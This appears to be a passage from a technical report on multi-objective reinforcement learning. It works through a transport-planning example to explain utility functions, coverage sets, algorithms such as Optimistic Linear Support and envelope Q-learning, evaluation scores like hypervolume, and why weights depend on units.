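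The second assumption requires much more of the planner, even though it leads to the same four policies. If a utility function represents the planner's preferences, they must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and their order can't cycle. The planner must either prefer one option or be indifferent when comparing A with B, B with D and, if mixtures are available, any two mixtures.

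Completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a scalar utility when there are finitely many options, because we can rank the options and number the ranks. With infinitely many value vectors, we need a further condition, and the economist Gérard Debreu proved that continuity is sufficient. Roughly, continuity means that if the planner prefers B to A, they still prefer B after any small enough changes to A and B.

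The standard example of a complete ranking without continuity is the lexicographic order, which ranks options as a dictionary orders words. Suppose the planner always prefers the option that preserves more landscape and considers commuter time only to break ties. The planner then ranks the five policies D, C, B, E, A, and the function 100V₂ + V₁ gives the same ranking. But the function misranks some mixtures of policies. Following E with probability 0.99 and D with probability 0.01 gives average values of (2.97, 6.04). This preserves slightly more landscape than B, so the planner prefers it, but the function assigns it 606.97 and B 607. With a multiplier larger than 100, the function still misranks mixtures with a smaller share of D.

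If the planner ranks every possible pair of scores this way, no utility function can represent the ranking. Suppose one did. For each landscape score x, it would have to give (1, x) a higher utility than (0, x), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gap for a higher landscape score would lie entirely above the gap for a lower one, so the gaps would never overlap. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every landscape score would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions.

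Rodriguez-Soto points out that researchers use lexicographic orders when one objective, such as safety, should take absolute precedence over performance, and that there is a substantial literature on algorithms for them.

Continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist, but not necessary. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a user who needs a minimum amount of some objective and gets a utility of 0 from anything less. That user's utility function is discontinuous at the threshold.

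### What linear weights add

With linear weights, the planner must also have a fixed exchange rate between objectives. At w = 2/3, a point of commuter time is worth exactly 2 points of landscape, whether the landscape is nearly intact or nearly ruined. A fixed rate can make sense for minerals that each sell at a set price per kilo, because the thousandth kilo is worth as much as the first. But there is no obvious reason why people would value landscapes and commuter time this way.

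A weaker condition is that the objectives contribute separately to utility. In their work on decisions with multiple objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call one version of this additive independence. It requires the planner's preferences between gambles to depend only on the probabilities for each objective taken separately. For example, the planner would be indifferent between an even gamble on (10, 10) or (0, 0) and an even gamble on (10, 0) or (0, 10), since both give time and landscape each an even chance of 10 or 0. The utility function is then a sum with one term per objective, but each term can be nonlinear. The planner with the target of 4 points has a nonlinear function of this kind, 10 min(V₁, 4) + 0.01V₁ for time plus V₂ for landscape. Additive independence therefore doesn't justify a CCS.

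Gambles also raise the question of when to apply the utility function. Under scalarized expected returns (SER), we average the results on each objective and then calculate the utility of those averages. Under expected scalarized returns (ESR), we calculate the utility of each run and then average the utilities. Rodriguez-Soto suggests SER for a commuter who takes a recommended route every day and cares about the average journey over months. ESR suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. The value vectors in this report's transport example are averages, so applying a utility function to them follows SER, as most of the literature does.

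SER and ESR always give the same value when utility is linear, but can give very different values when it is nonlinear. The planner's preferred mixture of B and D has a utility of 47.75 under SER. If B and D always produce the scores in the table, its utility under ESR is 30.61, which is 4/7 of B's 46.07 plus 3/7 of D's 10.

Only the lower figure fits the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Such a person can never prefer a gamble between B and D to both B and D. Under SER, the planner prefers this mixture to both, and so violates independence, as the planner with a constraint on landscape did.

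A user who judges policies only by their average scores, and who satisfies these axioms for every gamble between policies, must therefore have linear utility. The utility of a mixture of two policies must equal both the utility of its average scores and the average of the two policies' utilities. These are equal for every mixture only if the utility function is a straight line between any two value vectors. Anyone who wants a nonlinear utility function under SER has to give up independence for these gambles. This argument is a better defence of linear weights than simplicity, but it depends on the user caring only about averages.

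### A utility function without a best policy

Even a user who has a utility function may have no best policy. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) argues that the usual practice of returning an undominated set rests on two false assumptions: that every utility function has a policy that maximizes it, and that a utility function can express any preference. Rodriguez-Soto's 2026 paper extends the analysis, and its results for SER are directly relevant to coverage sets.

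The counterexample to the first assumption involves a single decision. An agent chooses, possibly at random, between an action with a reward of (1, 0) and one with a reward of (0, 1). The user mainly wants the second objective but insists that the agent not neglect the first entirely. The utility function is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above 0, where x and y are the expected rewards for the two objectives. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the utility is 2 − p/2 as long as p is above 0. This is 1.95 at p = 0.1 and 1.995 at p = 0.01. Lowering p keeps raising the utility until p reaches 0, where the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. The utility can therefore get arbitrarily close to 2, but no policy reaches it.

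This function is strictly increasing, so it belongs to the class for which researchers compute Pareto fronts. If a coverage set must contain an optimal policy for every function in that class, this problem has no coverage set. A PCS still exists because it is defined by dominance. It contains policies whose utility is as close to 2 as the user wants, but none that is optimal for the user.

Assuming continuity again solves the problem. Rodriguez-Soto proves that with finitely many states and actions, every continuous utility function has an optimal policy from any given state. This is because the available value vectors form a bounded region that includes its edges, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a region. The optimal policy can be stationary, though it may have to choose actions at random. If the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, as the planner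 did at first, a best one exists for any utility function, continuous or not.

It is harder for one policy to be optimal from every state, and sometimes impossible even when the utility function is continuous and strictly increasing. In another example, the utility function is √(x² + 1) + y/20, and the agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). From the start, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with utilities of about 4.16 and 4.17, so the second option is better. At the moment of choice, the remaining rewards have utilities of about 3.24 and 3.21, so the first option is better. No policy is optimal from both states, even if it randomizes.

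Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call such policies contradictory and want algorithms to check for them. But the conflict arises only if the user forgets the (1, 0) already collected. A user who cares about the total from start to finish should take the second option both times. A coverage set computed from the starting state is right for that user, as long as the agent sticks to its policy.

The guarantee for all states at once covers utility functions that apply a strictly increasing transformation to a linear function plus an optional constant. The transformation changes the utilities but not the order of the value vectors, so under SER a user with any such function ranks value vectors exactly as a user with fixed weights does.

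### Which preferences fit into a utility function?

Rodriguez-Soto proves a more encouraging result for the second assumption. Suppose the user's preferences are complete and transitive, and at least one available policy is maximal from every state, meaning that the user strictly prefers no other policy to it. Then some utility function, under SER, has exactly the same top choices as the user. Rodriguez-Soto calls this function "quasi-representative" because it may rank the remaining policies differently from the user.

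Lexicographic preferences meet these conditions. For the planner who puts landscape first, D is the single best option, even if mixtures are available. No utility function reproduces the planner's ranking of all possible scores, but many put D on top. D is also in the planner's CCS, so the planner loses nothing by choosing from {A, B, D}. Lexicographic preferences are the best-known example of preferences that no utility function can represent, but they are a weak objection to coverage sets.

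The theorem is of little help in finding a policy. In the proof, Rodriguez-Soto starts from the user's best option in each state, gives these options positive numbers in order of preference, and gives everything else 0. For the planner starting from a single state, the function assigns 1 to D and 0 to A, B, C and E. We can write it down only after learning that D is the favourite, and its values would not guide an algorithm maximizing it towards D. The function also gives B and E the same value, although B dominates E.

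The theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't show that users have them. Rodriguez-Soto defends completeness and transitivity as standard assumptions in decision theory and game theory. They are, but their common use isn't evidence that the preferences of planners, patients or committees satisfy them.

### Why researchers keep the premise

The assumption that a utility function can model each user's preferences is still standard. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) attributes it to the utility-based approach, which the paper calls the "more prevalent" of the two approaches. The paper's main experiments, however, score algorithms by their Pareto fronts, because it is often infeasible to specify a meaningful utility function for a benchmark in advance.

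Other recent work includes the premise in its terminology. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each weight vector as a preference and calls a preference "abandoned" if the utility at those weights falls below 90% of a baseline. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a preference w to turn the vector of returns into a utility, and evaluates performance over a target distribution of preferences.

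Such a distribution doesn't have to describe anyone's state of mind. If all values of w are equally likely, A is optimal for 33% of the weights, B for 30% and D for 36%. For a system that will serve thousands of people who each supply a weight, these percentages could be forecasts of demand for each policy. For one planner with a hidden weight, they could be the probability that each policy is best. For a planner with no weight, they are only the share of the interval from 0 to 1 where each policy is optimal.

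Roijers and colleagues defend the premise mainly because it lets researchers derive which set of policies is needed instead of stipulating the Pareto front. The derivation starts from what is known about the utility function and the permitted policies. If the result is the Pareto front, its use is now justified. If the result is a smaller set, the user has fewer policies to look through and the algorithm may have less to compute. Researchers also have to state their assumptions about the user, which makes those assumptions easier to dispute.

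Some of these benefits don't depend on a hidden utility function. When mixtures are available, "more is better" is enough to justify dropping C, so a CCS is sufficient for the axiomatic approach too. The assumption of a hidden utility function matters mainly when the user rules out random mixtures and the designer still drops policies like C because he or she assumes the user's utility is linear. The designer then needs evidence that the user has a fixed exchange rate between objectives.

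The other defence is that somebody has to select a policy, and that doing so amounts to applying a utility function. A planner who takes B over D, for example, has accepted less landscape in return for more commuter time. But we can always find a utility function that fits the choice, such as one that gives B a utility of 1 and everything else 0. That function would fit equally well if the planner had picked B at random, so the fit doesn't show that the planner applied a utility function.

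## How are coverage sets computed and scored?

Most algorithms for computing coverage sets generate their own weights, since the user hasn't supplied any, but they differ in how they use the weights.

### Solving for one weight at a time

The simplest way to build a CCS is to run an ordinary MDP solver at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and keep every policy it returns. But a grid can miss a policy that is optimal only between two grid points, and it wastes runs where one policy is optimal over a long stretch. Optimistic Linear Support, which Roijers and others developed in the 2010s, uses the results so far to pick the next weight. On the planner's five policies it works as follows:

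1. Solve at w = 0, where only landscape counts. The solver returns D, with a utility of 10. Solve at w = 1, where only commuter time counts. The solver returns A, also with 10.
2. The best known utility at each weight is now the larger of 10 − 10w and 10w. These two lines cross at a corner, w = 0.5, where both equal 5. Solve there. The solver returns B, with 6.5, so B joins the set.
3. B's line, 6 + w, crosses D's at w = 4/11 and A's at w = 2/3. Solve at 4/11. The highest utility is 6.36, which B and D already reach.
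4. Solve at 2/3. The highest utility is 6.67, which A and B already reach. No untested corners are left, so the algorithm stops with {A, B, D}.

Five runs are enough to cover infinitely many weights because each policy's utility is a straight line in w, and so is the best known utility between two neighbouring corners. If an undiscovered policy were better somewhere between those corners, it would also be better at one of them, and the solver has already checked both.

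The method is "optimistic" because it first checks the corner with the largest possible gain. The optimal utility at each weight is the highest of many straight lines, so between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the line joining them. After the first step, the optimum at w = 0.5 can therefore be at most 10, which is 5 more than the best known utility. After the second, the possible gain is 1.09 at w = 4/11 and 1 at w = 2/3. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 1.1 could stop there.

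All of this assumes that the solver finds the optimum. If a learning algorithm misses B at w = 0.5 and returns A again, the procedure finds no improvement and stops with {A, D}. With many objectives, there can also be too many corners to check. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, considered a version of the method intractable with more than three objectives.

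The method uses the weights only as test cases, so no user has to have those preferences. But because the test cases are all linear, the method never returns C.

### Keeping sets of value vectors

Another approach avoids solving for particular weights. Suppose the planner's five policies come from a two-stage plan. The region first builds either a railway, which scores (3, 0), or bus lanes, which score (0, 5). The second-stage options depend on that choice.

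| First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Railway (3, 0) | (7, 0) | A (10, 0) |
| Railway (3, 0) | (4, 6) | B (7, 6) |
| Railway (3, 0) | (0, 6) | E (3, 6) |
| Bus lanes (0, 5) | (4, 2) | C (4, 7) |
| Bus lanes (0, 5) | (0, 5) | D (0, 10) |

With a single reward, an algorithm called value iteration works backwards through such a plan. It finds the best value obtainable from each second-stage situation, then uses those values to choose the first stage. With two objectives there may be no single best value, so the algorithm keeps a set of value vectors for each situation.

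After the railway, (4, 6) dominates (0, 6), so the algorithm drops (0, 6) and never has to evaluate E as a whole. After the bus lanes, neither option dominates the other. Adding the first-stage scores gives A and B for the railway, and C and D for the bus lanes. The algorithm then combines these four and prunes again. If it removes only dominated vectors, it keeps all four, which form a PCS. If it removes every vector that isn't optimal under any linear weight, it drops C and returns a CCS.

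Convex hull value iteration prunes value vectors that are not optimal for any linear weighting of the objectives. Pareto Q-learning prunes only Pareto-dominated vectors, so it needs no weights and assumes only that more of each objective is better. Unlike convex hull value iteration, it learns from experience and doesn't need a known model of the transitions.

The agent must remember which vector it is aiming for. If the planner picks B, then after building the railway the agent has to choose the option worth (4, 6), although (7, 0) is also in the stored set.

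The main difficulty is the size of the sets. If building the railway could lead by chance to either of two situations, each with three options, the planner would need to choose an option for each situation, giving nine combinations. Ten possible situations would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Pruning removes many combinations, but Yang and colleagues still consider difficulty scaling up to be the main drawback of methods that maintain explicit sets.

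### One network for every weight

Their own method trains a single neural network that takes the weights and the current state as inputs. The same network behaves differently at w = 0.8 and at w = 0.2. It doesn't store the coverage set as a list, so to see the set, somebody has to run the network at many weights and record the results.

For each action, the network estimates the value vector the agent will get if it takes that action now and then acts as well as possible for weights w. Ordinary Q-learning improves estimates of this kind step by step. It adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best next action, and moves the old estimate towards that total. With several objectives, the best next action depends on the weights. Earlier methods compared only the estimates that the network makes for w itself. The new method, called envelope Q-learning, also uses its estimates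 for other weights w′. The total it moves towards is

r + γQ(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* are the a′ and w′ that maximize w · Q(s′, a′, w′).

Here r is the reward vector, s′ is the next state, and the dot means multiplying each objective by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the network has swapped two of the planner's policies, with D at w = 0.5 and B at w = 0.3. At w = 0.5, D has a utility of 5 and B has 6.5. An update that considers only the estimates for w = 0.5 can't use B. The envelope update also considers the estimates for w = 0.3, so it uses B, and it corrects the mistake at w = 0.3 in the same way.

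The designer picks the distribution from which the weights are sampled. The reward vector doesn't depend on the weights, so the system can reuse each recorded step with many sampled weights. Yang and colleagues prove that, without a neural network's approximations, repeated updates lead to the optimal utility at every weight.

One test of envelope Q-learning used a decision tree with 64 end points, each of which gave different amounts of six nutrients and was optimal for some weights. The score was a coverage ratio, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of returned vectors that belong to the true CCS and R is the share of the CCS that the algorithm found. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987, and an earlier method that also used one network scored 0.914. On a simpler task the scores were closer, at 0.994 and 0.989. Both methods did worse when the tree had 128 end points.

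In the planner example, the coverage ratio of {A, D} is 0.8, because P is 1 and R is 2/3. {A, B, C, D} scores 0.86 rather than 1 because C counts as an error, even though the planner who promised commuters 4 points likes C best.

### Hypervolume, expected utility and maximum utility loss

The coverage ratio requires the true CCS, which nobody knows for most realistic problems. Researchers therefore usually compare algorithms by hypervolume and expected utility.

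Hypervolume measures the region that a set of value vectors dominates, down to a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), B dominates a rectangle 7 wide and 6 high, so {B} has a hypervolume of 42. A and D each score 0 on one objective, so their rectangles have no area and {A, D} has a hypervolume of 0. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) makes all the rectangles larger. {B} then has a hypervolume of 17 × 16 = 272 and {A, D} has 300, so {A, D} now ranks higher.

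Expected utility is the average, over a probability distribution of weights, of the utility a user gets from the best policy in the set. If all values of w between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected utility of a set S is

EU(S) = ∫₀¹ max over π in S of [wV₁(π) + (1 − w)V₂(π)] dw.

For {A, B, D}, we integrate D's utility from 0 to 4/11, B's from 4/11 to 2/3, and A's from 2/3 to 1. The three integrals are 2.98, 1.97 and 2.78, which add up to 7.73. For {A, D}, the two halves contribute 3.75 each, for a total of 7.5. Leaving out B therefore lowers the score by only 0.23.

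But the loss from omitting B depends on how the weights are distributed. If they are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6, omitting B lowers expected utility from 6.5 for {A, B, D} to 5.5 for {A, D}. If every user has a weight below 0.3, omitting B makes no difference.

Maximum utility loss is the largest amount by which a set falls short of the optimal utility at any weight. For {A, D} it is 1.5, at w = 0.5, where B would give 6.5 and the set gives 5. Computing this score requires a range of weights, but no probabilities, and the optimal utilities or at least upper limits on them. Optimistic Linear Support computes such limits as it runs, and the possible gains of 5 and then 1.09 were upper limits on the maximum utility loss.

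| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility, w from 0 to 1 | Expected utility, w from 0.4 to 0.6 | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | 42 | 272 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| {A, D} | 0 | 300 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| {A, B, D} | 42 | 342 | 7.73 | 6.5 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 46 | 346 | 7.73 | 6.5 | 0 |

Adding C raises the hypervolume by 4 but doesn't change the other two scores. Any undominated vector can raise the hypervolume, but only policies that are optimal for some linear weight can improve the other two.

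Many papers also report sparsity, which measures how far apart neighbouring vectors are. Lower values are supposed to be better, but an algorithm that returns a single vector gets a perfect score of 0.

### Tracing the front without jumps

Under linear weights, the planner's best policy jumps from D to B at w = 4/11, where the tie leaves a network without a single target. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, remove the jump by changing the utility function. They use a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function, which favours the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The smoothed shortfall is

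τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − Vₖ)/τ),

where ωₖ is the weight on objective k, Iₖ is a level that no policy exceeds on that objective, and τ is a small positive number. With levels of 10 and weights of 1/3 and 2/3, C has weighted shortfalls of 2 and 2. At τ = 0.1 the formula gives 2.07, close to the unsmoothed value of 2.

For problems with finitely many states and actions where stochastic policies are allowed, Kubo and colleagues prove that each choice of positive weights selects exactly one value vector, and that this vector is on the Pareto front. Each point on the front is selected by some choice of positive weights. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights moves the selected vector only slightly, so varying the weights in small steps traces out the front.

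Their algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), finds the selected vector by repeating four steps:

1. Compute the value vector of the current policy.
2. For each objective, compute how fast utility would rise if that objective improved slightly.
3. Use these rates as temporary linear weights, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP.
4. Improve the policy for that MDP, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

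With weights of 1/3 and 2/3 again and τ = 1, policy B has weighted shortfalls of 1 on commuter time and 2.67 on landscape, so when B is the current policy, landscape gets 91% of the temporary weight. When the current policy is D, which has no shortfall on landscape, commuter time gets 93%. The temporary weights therefore move the policy towards a point between B and D. After k rounds, the remaining loss of utility is at most a constant divided by k.

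These proofs don't cover neural networks, so the evidence for the practical version comes from experiments. Kubo and colleagues compared a neural-network version of CMDPI with five other methods, including a simpler variant of their own. They used eight tasks with two to six objectives from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems, and trained each method eight times on each task, for 2 million steps each time. CMDPI had an average rank of 1.75 by hypervolume, well ahead of the next method at 3.00. By expected utility, its average rank was 3.12, compared with 3.38 for the next method, and both of these ranks have a margin of error of more than half a place. It had the highest expected utility on only one of the eight tasks.

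On the FishWood task, CMDPI ranked first by hypervolume but fifth of six by expected utility, so either score alone would give a misleading impression of the other. The hypervolume ranks also depend on a reference point, which Kubo and colleagues set after all the runs at the lowest value any method had reached on each objective. This treats all the methods alike, but one very bad run by any method can change the others' scores, and possibly their order.

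Kubo and colleagues tested only the simpler variant on eight further tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling the joints of a simulated robot, because the full update is hard to keep stable on these tasks. Among methods that don't learn a model of the environment, this variant tied for the best rank by hypervolume and came a close second by expected utility.

### When a network neglects some of the weights

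A network that accepts every weight may still perform badly at many of them. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Bonin, Strickland and Durand, traces one such failure to hindsight relabeling, a popular technique for learning more from recorded experience.

The technique comes from tasks with goals. If a robot sets out for one place and ends up in another, the system can store the attempt as a successful trip to the second place. The multi-objective version changes the weights rather than the goal. If the agent was pursuing w = 0.5 and collected (3, 6), the system stores the attempt as if w had been 3/9, or 1/3. Any place the robot reaches is a valid goal, but the trade-off an agent produces may be a poor result for the matching weights. For example, (3, 6) is the vector of policy E, which is only fourth best of the planner's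 five policies at w = 1/3.

Bonin and colleagues tested relabeling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, which makes 36 combinations, usually with 16 runs of 150,000 steps each. They first corrected the standard formula, which gives no weight to objectives that are always negative, such as penalties for energy use. Relabeling still reduced expected utility in 19 combinations, by up to four standard deviations. It increased expected utility in one and had no clear effect in the other 16.

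To find out what had gone wrong, they measured coverage in two ways. Effective coverage starts from the share of weights ρₖ at which each vector in the set is optimal:

C = exp(−Σₖ ρₖ ln ρₖ).

For {A, B, D}, the shares are 33%, 30% and 36%, and C is 2.99, so the set offers almost three equally useful choices. For {A, D}, C is 2. Relabeling lowered the average from 2.6 to 1.9. But C doesn't measure how good the choices are, so it would still be 2.99 if every score of A, B and D fell by half.

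The other measure, abandoned preference mass, is the share of weights at which a set's utility is below 90% of the baseline's. With {A, B, D} as the baseline, {A, D} abandons the weights between 0.42 and 0.59, or 17% of them. In the combinations that relabeling harmed, it abandoned 69% of the weights on average. The size of the harm also correlated much more strongly with this measure (−0.73) than with C (0.40). Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger correlation is partly built in, since they calculate abandoned mass and expected utility from the same value vectors.

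They attribute the harm to the network training on too narrow a range of weights. On one task, relabeling half the recorded steps did no measurable harm, while relabeling all of them lowered performance by about 3.5 standard deviations. They propose storing a blend of 75% of the weights the agent was pursuing and 25% of the weights that match its result. In the example above, the stored w would be 0.46. The blend undid the harm in 16 of the 19 combinations and cut the average abandoned mass from 69% to 6%.

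In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, however, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) added relabeling to one of the same four algorithms and reported wider fronts on four of six tasks. One of those four tasks was a simulated hopping robot with two objectives, where Bonin and colleagues found some of the worst damage from relabeling. Shianifar and colleagues trained for twice as long, which may account for part of the difference. Their plotted fronts also pool the results of five runs, which can hide a collapse. If one run finds only A and another finds only D, the pooled front contains both, even though each network found only one.

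In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) instead try to prevent collapse through the training objective, by penalizing a network that responds to different weights in the same way. On a two-objective hopping task, their method had an expected utility of 248, compared with 234 for the best of five competing methods. Nobody seems to have tested yet whether it also withstands relabeling.

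### What the scores mean for a user without weights

No user supplied the weights in these evaluations. Yang and colleagues tested a restaurant-booking assistant on 5,000 dialogues with preferences drawn uniformly at random, and the 2026 papers by Kubo and colleagues and by Bonin and colleagues use fixed grids of weights. The results show how well a network responds to the weights it receives, but they don't test whether users have such weights.

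Expected utility is hard to interpret for a planner who has no weights, because it averages over utility functions that are not the planner's. The effect of a uniform distribution over weights also depends on the units, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. If landscape is scored out of 100 instead of 10, B becomes (7, 60) and D becomes (0, 100). With w still uniform, D is then optimal for 85% of the weights instead of 36%, although the policies are the same.

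Abandoned preference mass has a similar problem because it depends on where the scores' zero point is set. If we add 10 points to every score, {A, D} gives at least 90.9% of the baseline utility at every weight, and its abandoned preference mass falls from 17% to 0%.

Hypervolume involves no weights, and a change of units multiplies every set's hypervolume by the same factor. It is also consistent with dominance. If for every policy in one set there is a policy in a second set that is at least as good on both objectives, the second set's hypervolume is at least as high. These properties make hypervolume the more natural score for a user who knows only that more is better. But a higher hypervolume doesn't show that a set is better for such a user. With the reference point (−10, −10), {A, D} has a higher hypervolume than {B}, yet a planner who can't compare A, B and D has no reason to prefer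 the first set.

Maximum utility loss is more informative, even though its definition refers to weights. If a set has a maximum utility loss of L over all linear weights, the minimax theorem from game theory implies that for every available policy, some mixture of policies in the set falls short of it by at most L on each objective. For example, the set {A, D} has a maximum utility loss of 1.5. Following A with probability 0.55 and D with probability 0.45 gives average scores of (5.5, 4.5), which is exactly 1.5 below B on both objectives. A planner who accepts average scores can rely on this guarantee without having any weights.

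## What happens when the weights are revealed?

A coverage set prepares the system for weights that nobody has stated yet. If the utility function is linear and the planner states the weights, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with one reward per step, so the system no longer needs the set.

### From two rewards to one

Let rₜ be the reward vector at step t, and let w stand for the whole list of weights. The utility of a policy π is then

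w · V(π) = w · E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w · rₜ)].

The first step replaces the value vector with its definition, the expected discounted total of the rewards. The second moves the weights inside the average and the sum. This is allowed because weighting the totals and adding them gives the same number as weighting and adding the rewards at each step, then taking the total. The right-hand side is the value of π in an MDP whose only reward at step t is w · rₜ. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are unchanged. Yang and colleagues say that a MOMDP with fixed weights "collapses into a standard MDP".

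Revealing the weights saves work. In the two-stage plan from the last section, for example, a weight of 0.5 on each objective turns every reward vector into a single number.

| First stage | Reward | Second stage | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway (3, 0) | 1.5 | (7, 0) | 3.5 | A 5 |
| Railway (3, 0) | 1.5 | (4, 6) | 5 | B 6.5 |
| Railway (3, 0) | 1.5 | (0, 6) | 3 | E 4.5 |
| Bus lanes (0, 5) | 2.5 | (4, 2) | 3 | C 5.5 |
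| Bus lanes (0, 5) | 2.5 | (0, 5) | 2.5 | D 5 |

Working backwards, the algorithm finds that the best second stage is worth 5 after the railway and 3 after the bus lanes. Adding the first-stage rewards gives 6.5 for the railway and 5.5 for the bus lanes, so the algorithm builds the railway. It keeps one number for each situation, whereas the multi-objective version had to keep a set of vectors. Roijers and colleagues give one reason to keep the objectives separate even when the weights are known. In large problems the system has to approximate the values, and the separate values may be easier to approximate than their weighted sum.

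They also describe a different way to read the weights, which White and Kim proposed in 1980. In this reading, only one of the objectives counts and the agent doesn't know which. The weights are the probabilities it assigns to the objectives, and nothing it observes ever changes them. An agent that gives commuter time a 50% chance of being the objective that counts makes exactly the same choices as a planner with w = 0.5. Only the calculation is the same, though, because the planner cares about both objectives.

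### Every trade-off gets a price

Dominance ranks only two of the ten possible pairs of policies, since B and C both dominate E. A weight makes the other eight comparable too. At w = 0.5, B scores 6.5, C scores 5.5, A and D score 5 each, and E scores 4.5. A planner who had found A and D impossible to compare now counts as indifferent between them.

The weight also sets an exchange rate between the objectives. A point of landscape is worth (1 − w)/w points of commuter time, which is 1 point at w = 0.5 and 3 points at w = 0.25. At w = 0.25, D scores highest with 7.5, followed by B and C with 6.25 each, E with 5.25 and A with 2.5.

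We can get the same result by comparing neighbouring policies along the front. Moving from A to B gives up 3 points of time and gains 6 of landscape, a rate of 0.5 points of time per point of landscape. Moving from B to D gives up 7 points of time and gains 4 of landscape, a rate of 1.75. A planner willing to give up at most 1 point of time per point of landscape makes the first move and stops at B. A planner willing to give up as many as 3 makes both moves and ends at D. The weights at which the best policy changes, 2/3 and 4/11, are these two rates written as weights.

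Calling the objectives commensurable means that once the weight is known, any loss of landscape, such as a lost view, can be converted into an equivalent amount of commuter time. This includes losses the planner has never thought about.

### Weights mean nothing without units

Roijers and colleagues first describe weights as the relative importance of the objectives, which is how most people would read them. In their more exact formal account, a weight is how much one unit of an objective contributes to utility. In their mining example, the weights are the prices of the minerals per kilo, scaled to add up to 1. For a mine that produces a few grams of gold and thousands of tonnes of iron ore, the weight on gold would therefore be almost 1, even though nearly all the mine's income came from iron.

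Suppose the planner has a weight of 0.5 on each objective, and a colleague starts scoring landscape out of 100 instead of 10. A point of landscape is now a tenth of what it was, so its weight relative to commuter time has to fall to a tenth as well. In general, if we multiply the landscape scores by k, the weight on commuter time has to change from w to

w′ = kw/(kw + 1 − w).

With w = 0.5 and k = 10, w′ is 10/11, or about 0.91. Weights of 0.91 and 0.09 on the new scale represent the same priorities as equal weights on the old one. If the planner still asks for equal weights, D has a utility of 50 on the new scale, C 37 and B 33.5, so the system switches from B to D although neither the policies nor the planner's priorities have changed.

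Adding a constant, by comparison, does not change the ranking. If every landscape score rises by 5, all the utilities rise by equal amounts.

The same applies when the weights are given in money. If a point of commuter time is worth €2 million and a point of landscape €6 million, B is worth €50 million and D €60 million. Dividing by €8 million gives a weight of 0.25 on commuter time and the earlier utilities of 6.25 and 7.5. This preserves the ranking but loses the euro amounts, which the planner would need to decide whether D is worth its construction costs.

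A planner who says "I would give up 3 points of time for 1 point of landscape" has revealed a weight, because the statement specifies the units. "Landscape matters more to me" does not reveal one. The planner may mean that they would rather lose all the time savings than the whole landscape, or that one point of landscape is worth more than one point of time. These two meanings are equivalent only if both objectives span the same number of points.

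### A nonlinear utility function gives one scale but often no reward

Now suppose the planner reveals the utility function with the 4-point target, u = 10 min(V₁, 4) + V₂ + 0.01V₁. This function also puts every option on one scale, with C first at 47.04 and B second at 46.07. But the exchange rate depends on the current commuter time score. A point of commuter time is worth 10.01 points of landscape below the target and only 0.01 above it.

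The reduction to one reward fails because we can no longer move the utility function inside the sum. If we apply u to each stage separately, B gets 30.03 for the railway and 46.04 for the stage worth (4, 6), or 76.07 in all. C gets 5 for the bus lanes and 42.04 for the second stage, or 47.04 in all. An agent that maximized this reward would choose B, but the planner prefers C. The railway already supplies 3 of the 4 points promised to commuters, yet B's second stage earns full credit for 4 more.

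Roijers and colleagues show the same failure with the Chebyshev function, using two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total, (3, 3), equals the target, so its utility is 0. Applied to each step separately, the function gives −1.515 each time, which sums to −3.03.

In the planner's case, the designer can fix this by rewarding each stage with the increase in u that it brings. The reward for the railway is still 30.03, but the reward for the stage worth (4, 6) is now only the remaining 16.04, so B's total is 46.07, as it should be. This works because the agent can work out its past rewards from what it has built. In a longer problem the state would have to include the rewards received so far.

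Random outcomes create a further difficulty. The repaired reward adds up to the utility of a single run, so maximizing it suits a planner who follows ESR but not one who follows SER. If every policy's scores are certain, the mixture of B and D compares with C as follows.

| | Utility of the average scores (SER) | Average utility of the runs (ESR) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of B and D | 47.75 | 30.61 |
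| C | 47.04 | 47.04 |

The planner has fully revealed the utility function, but this does not settle the choice, because the mixture is the best option under one interpretation and far from the best under the other.

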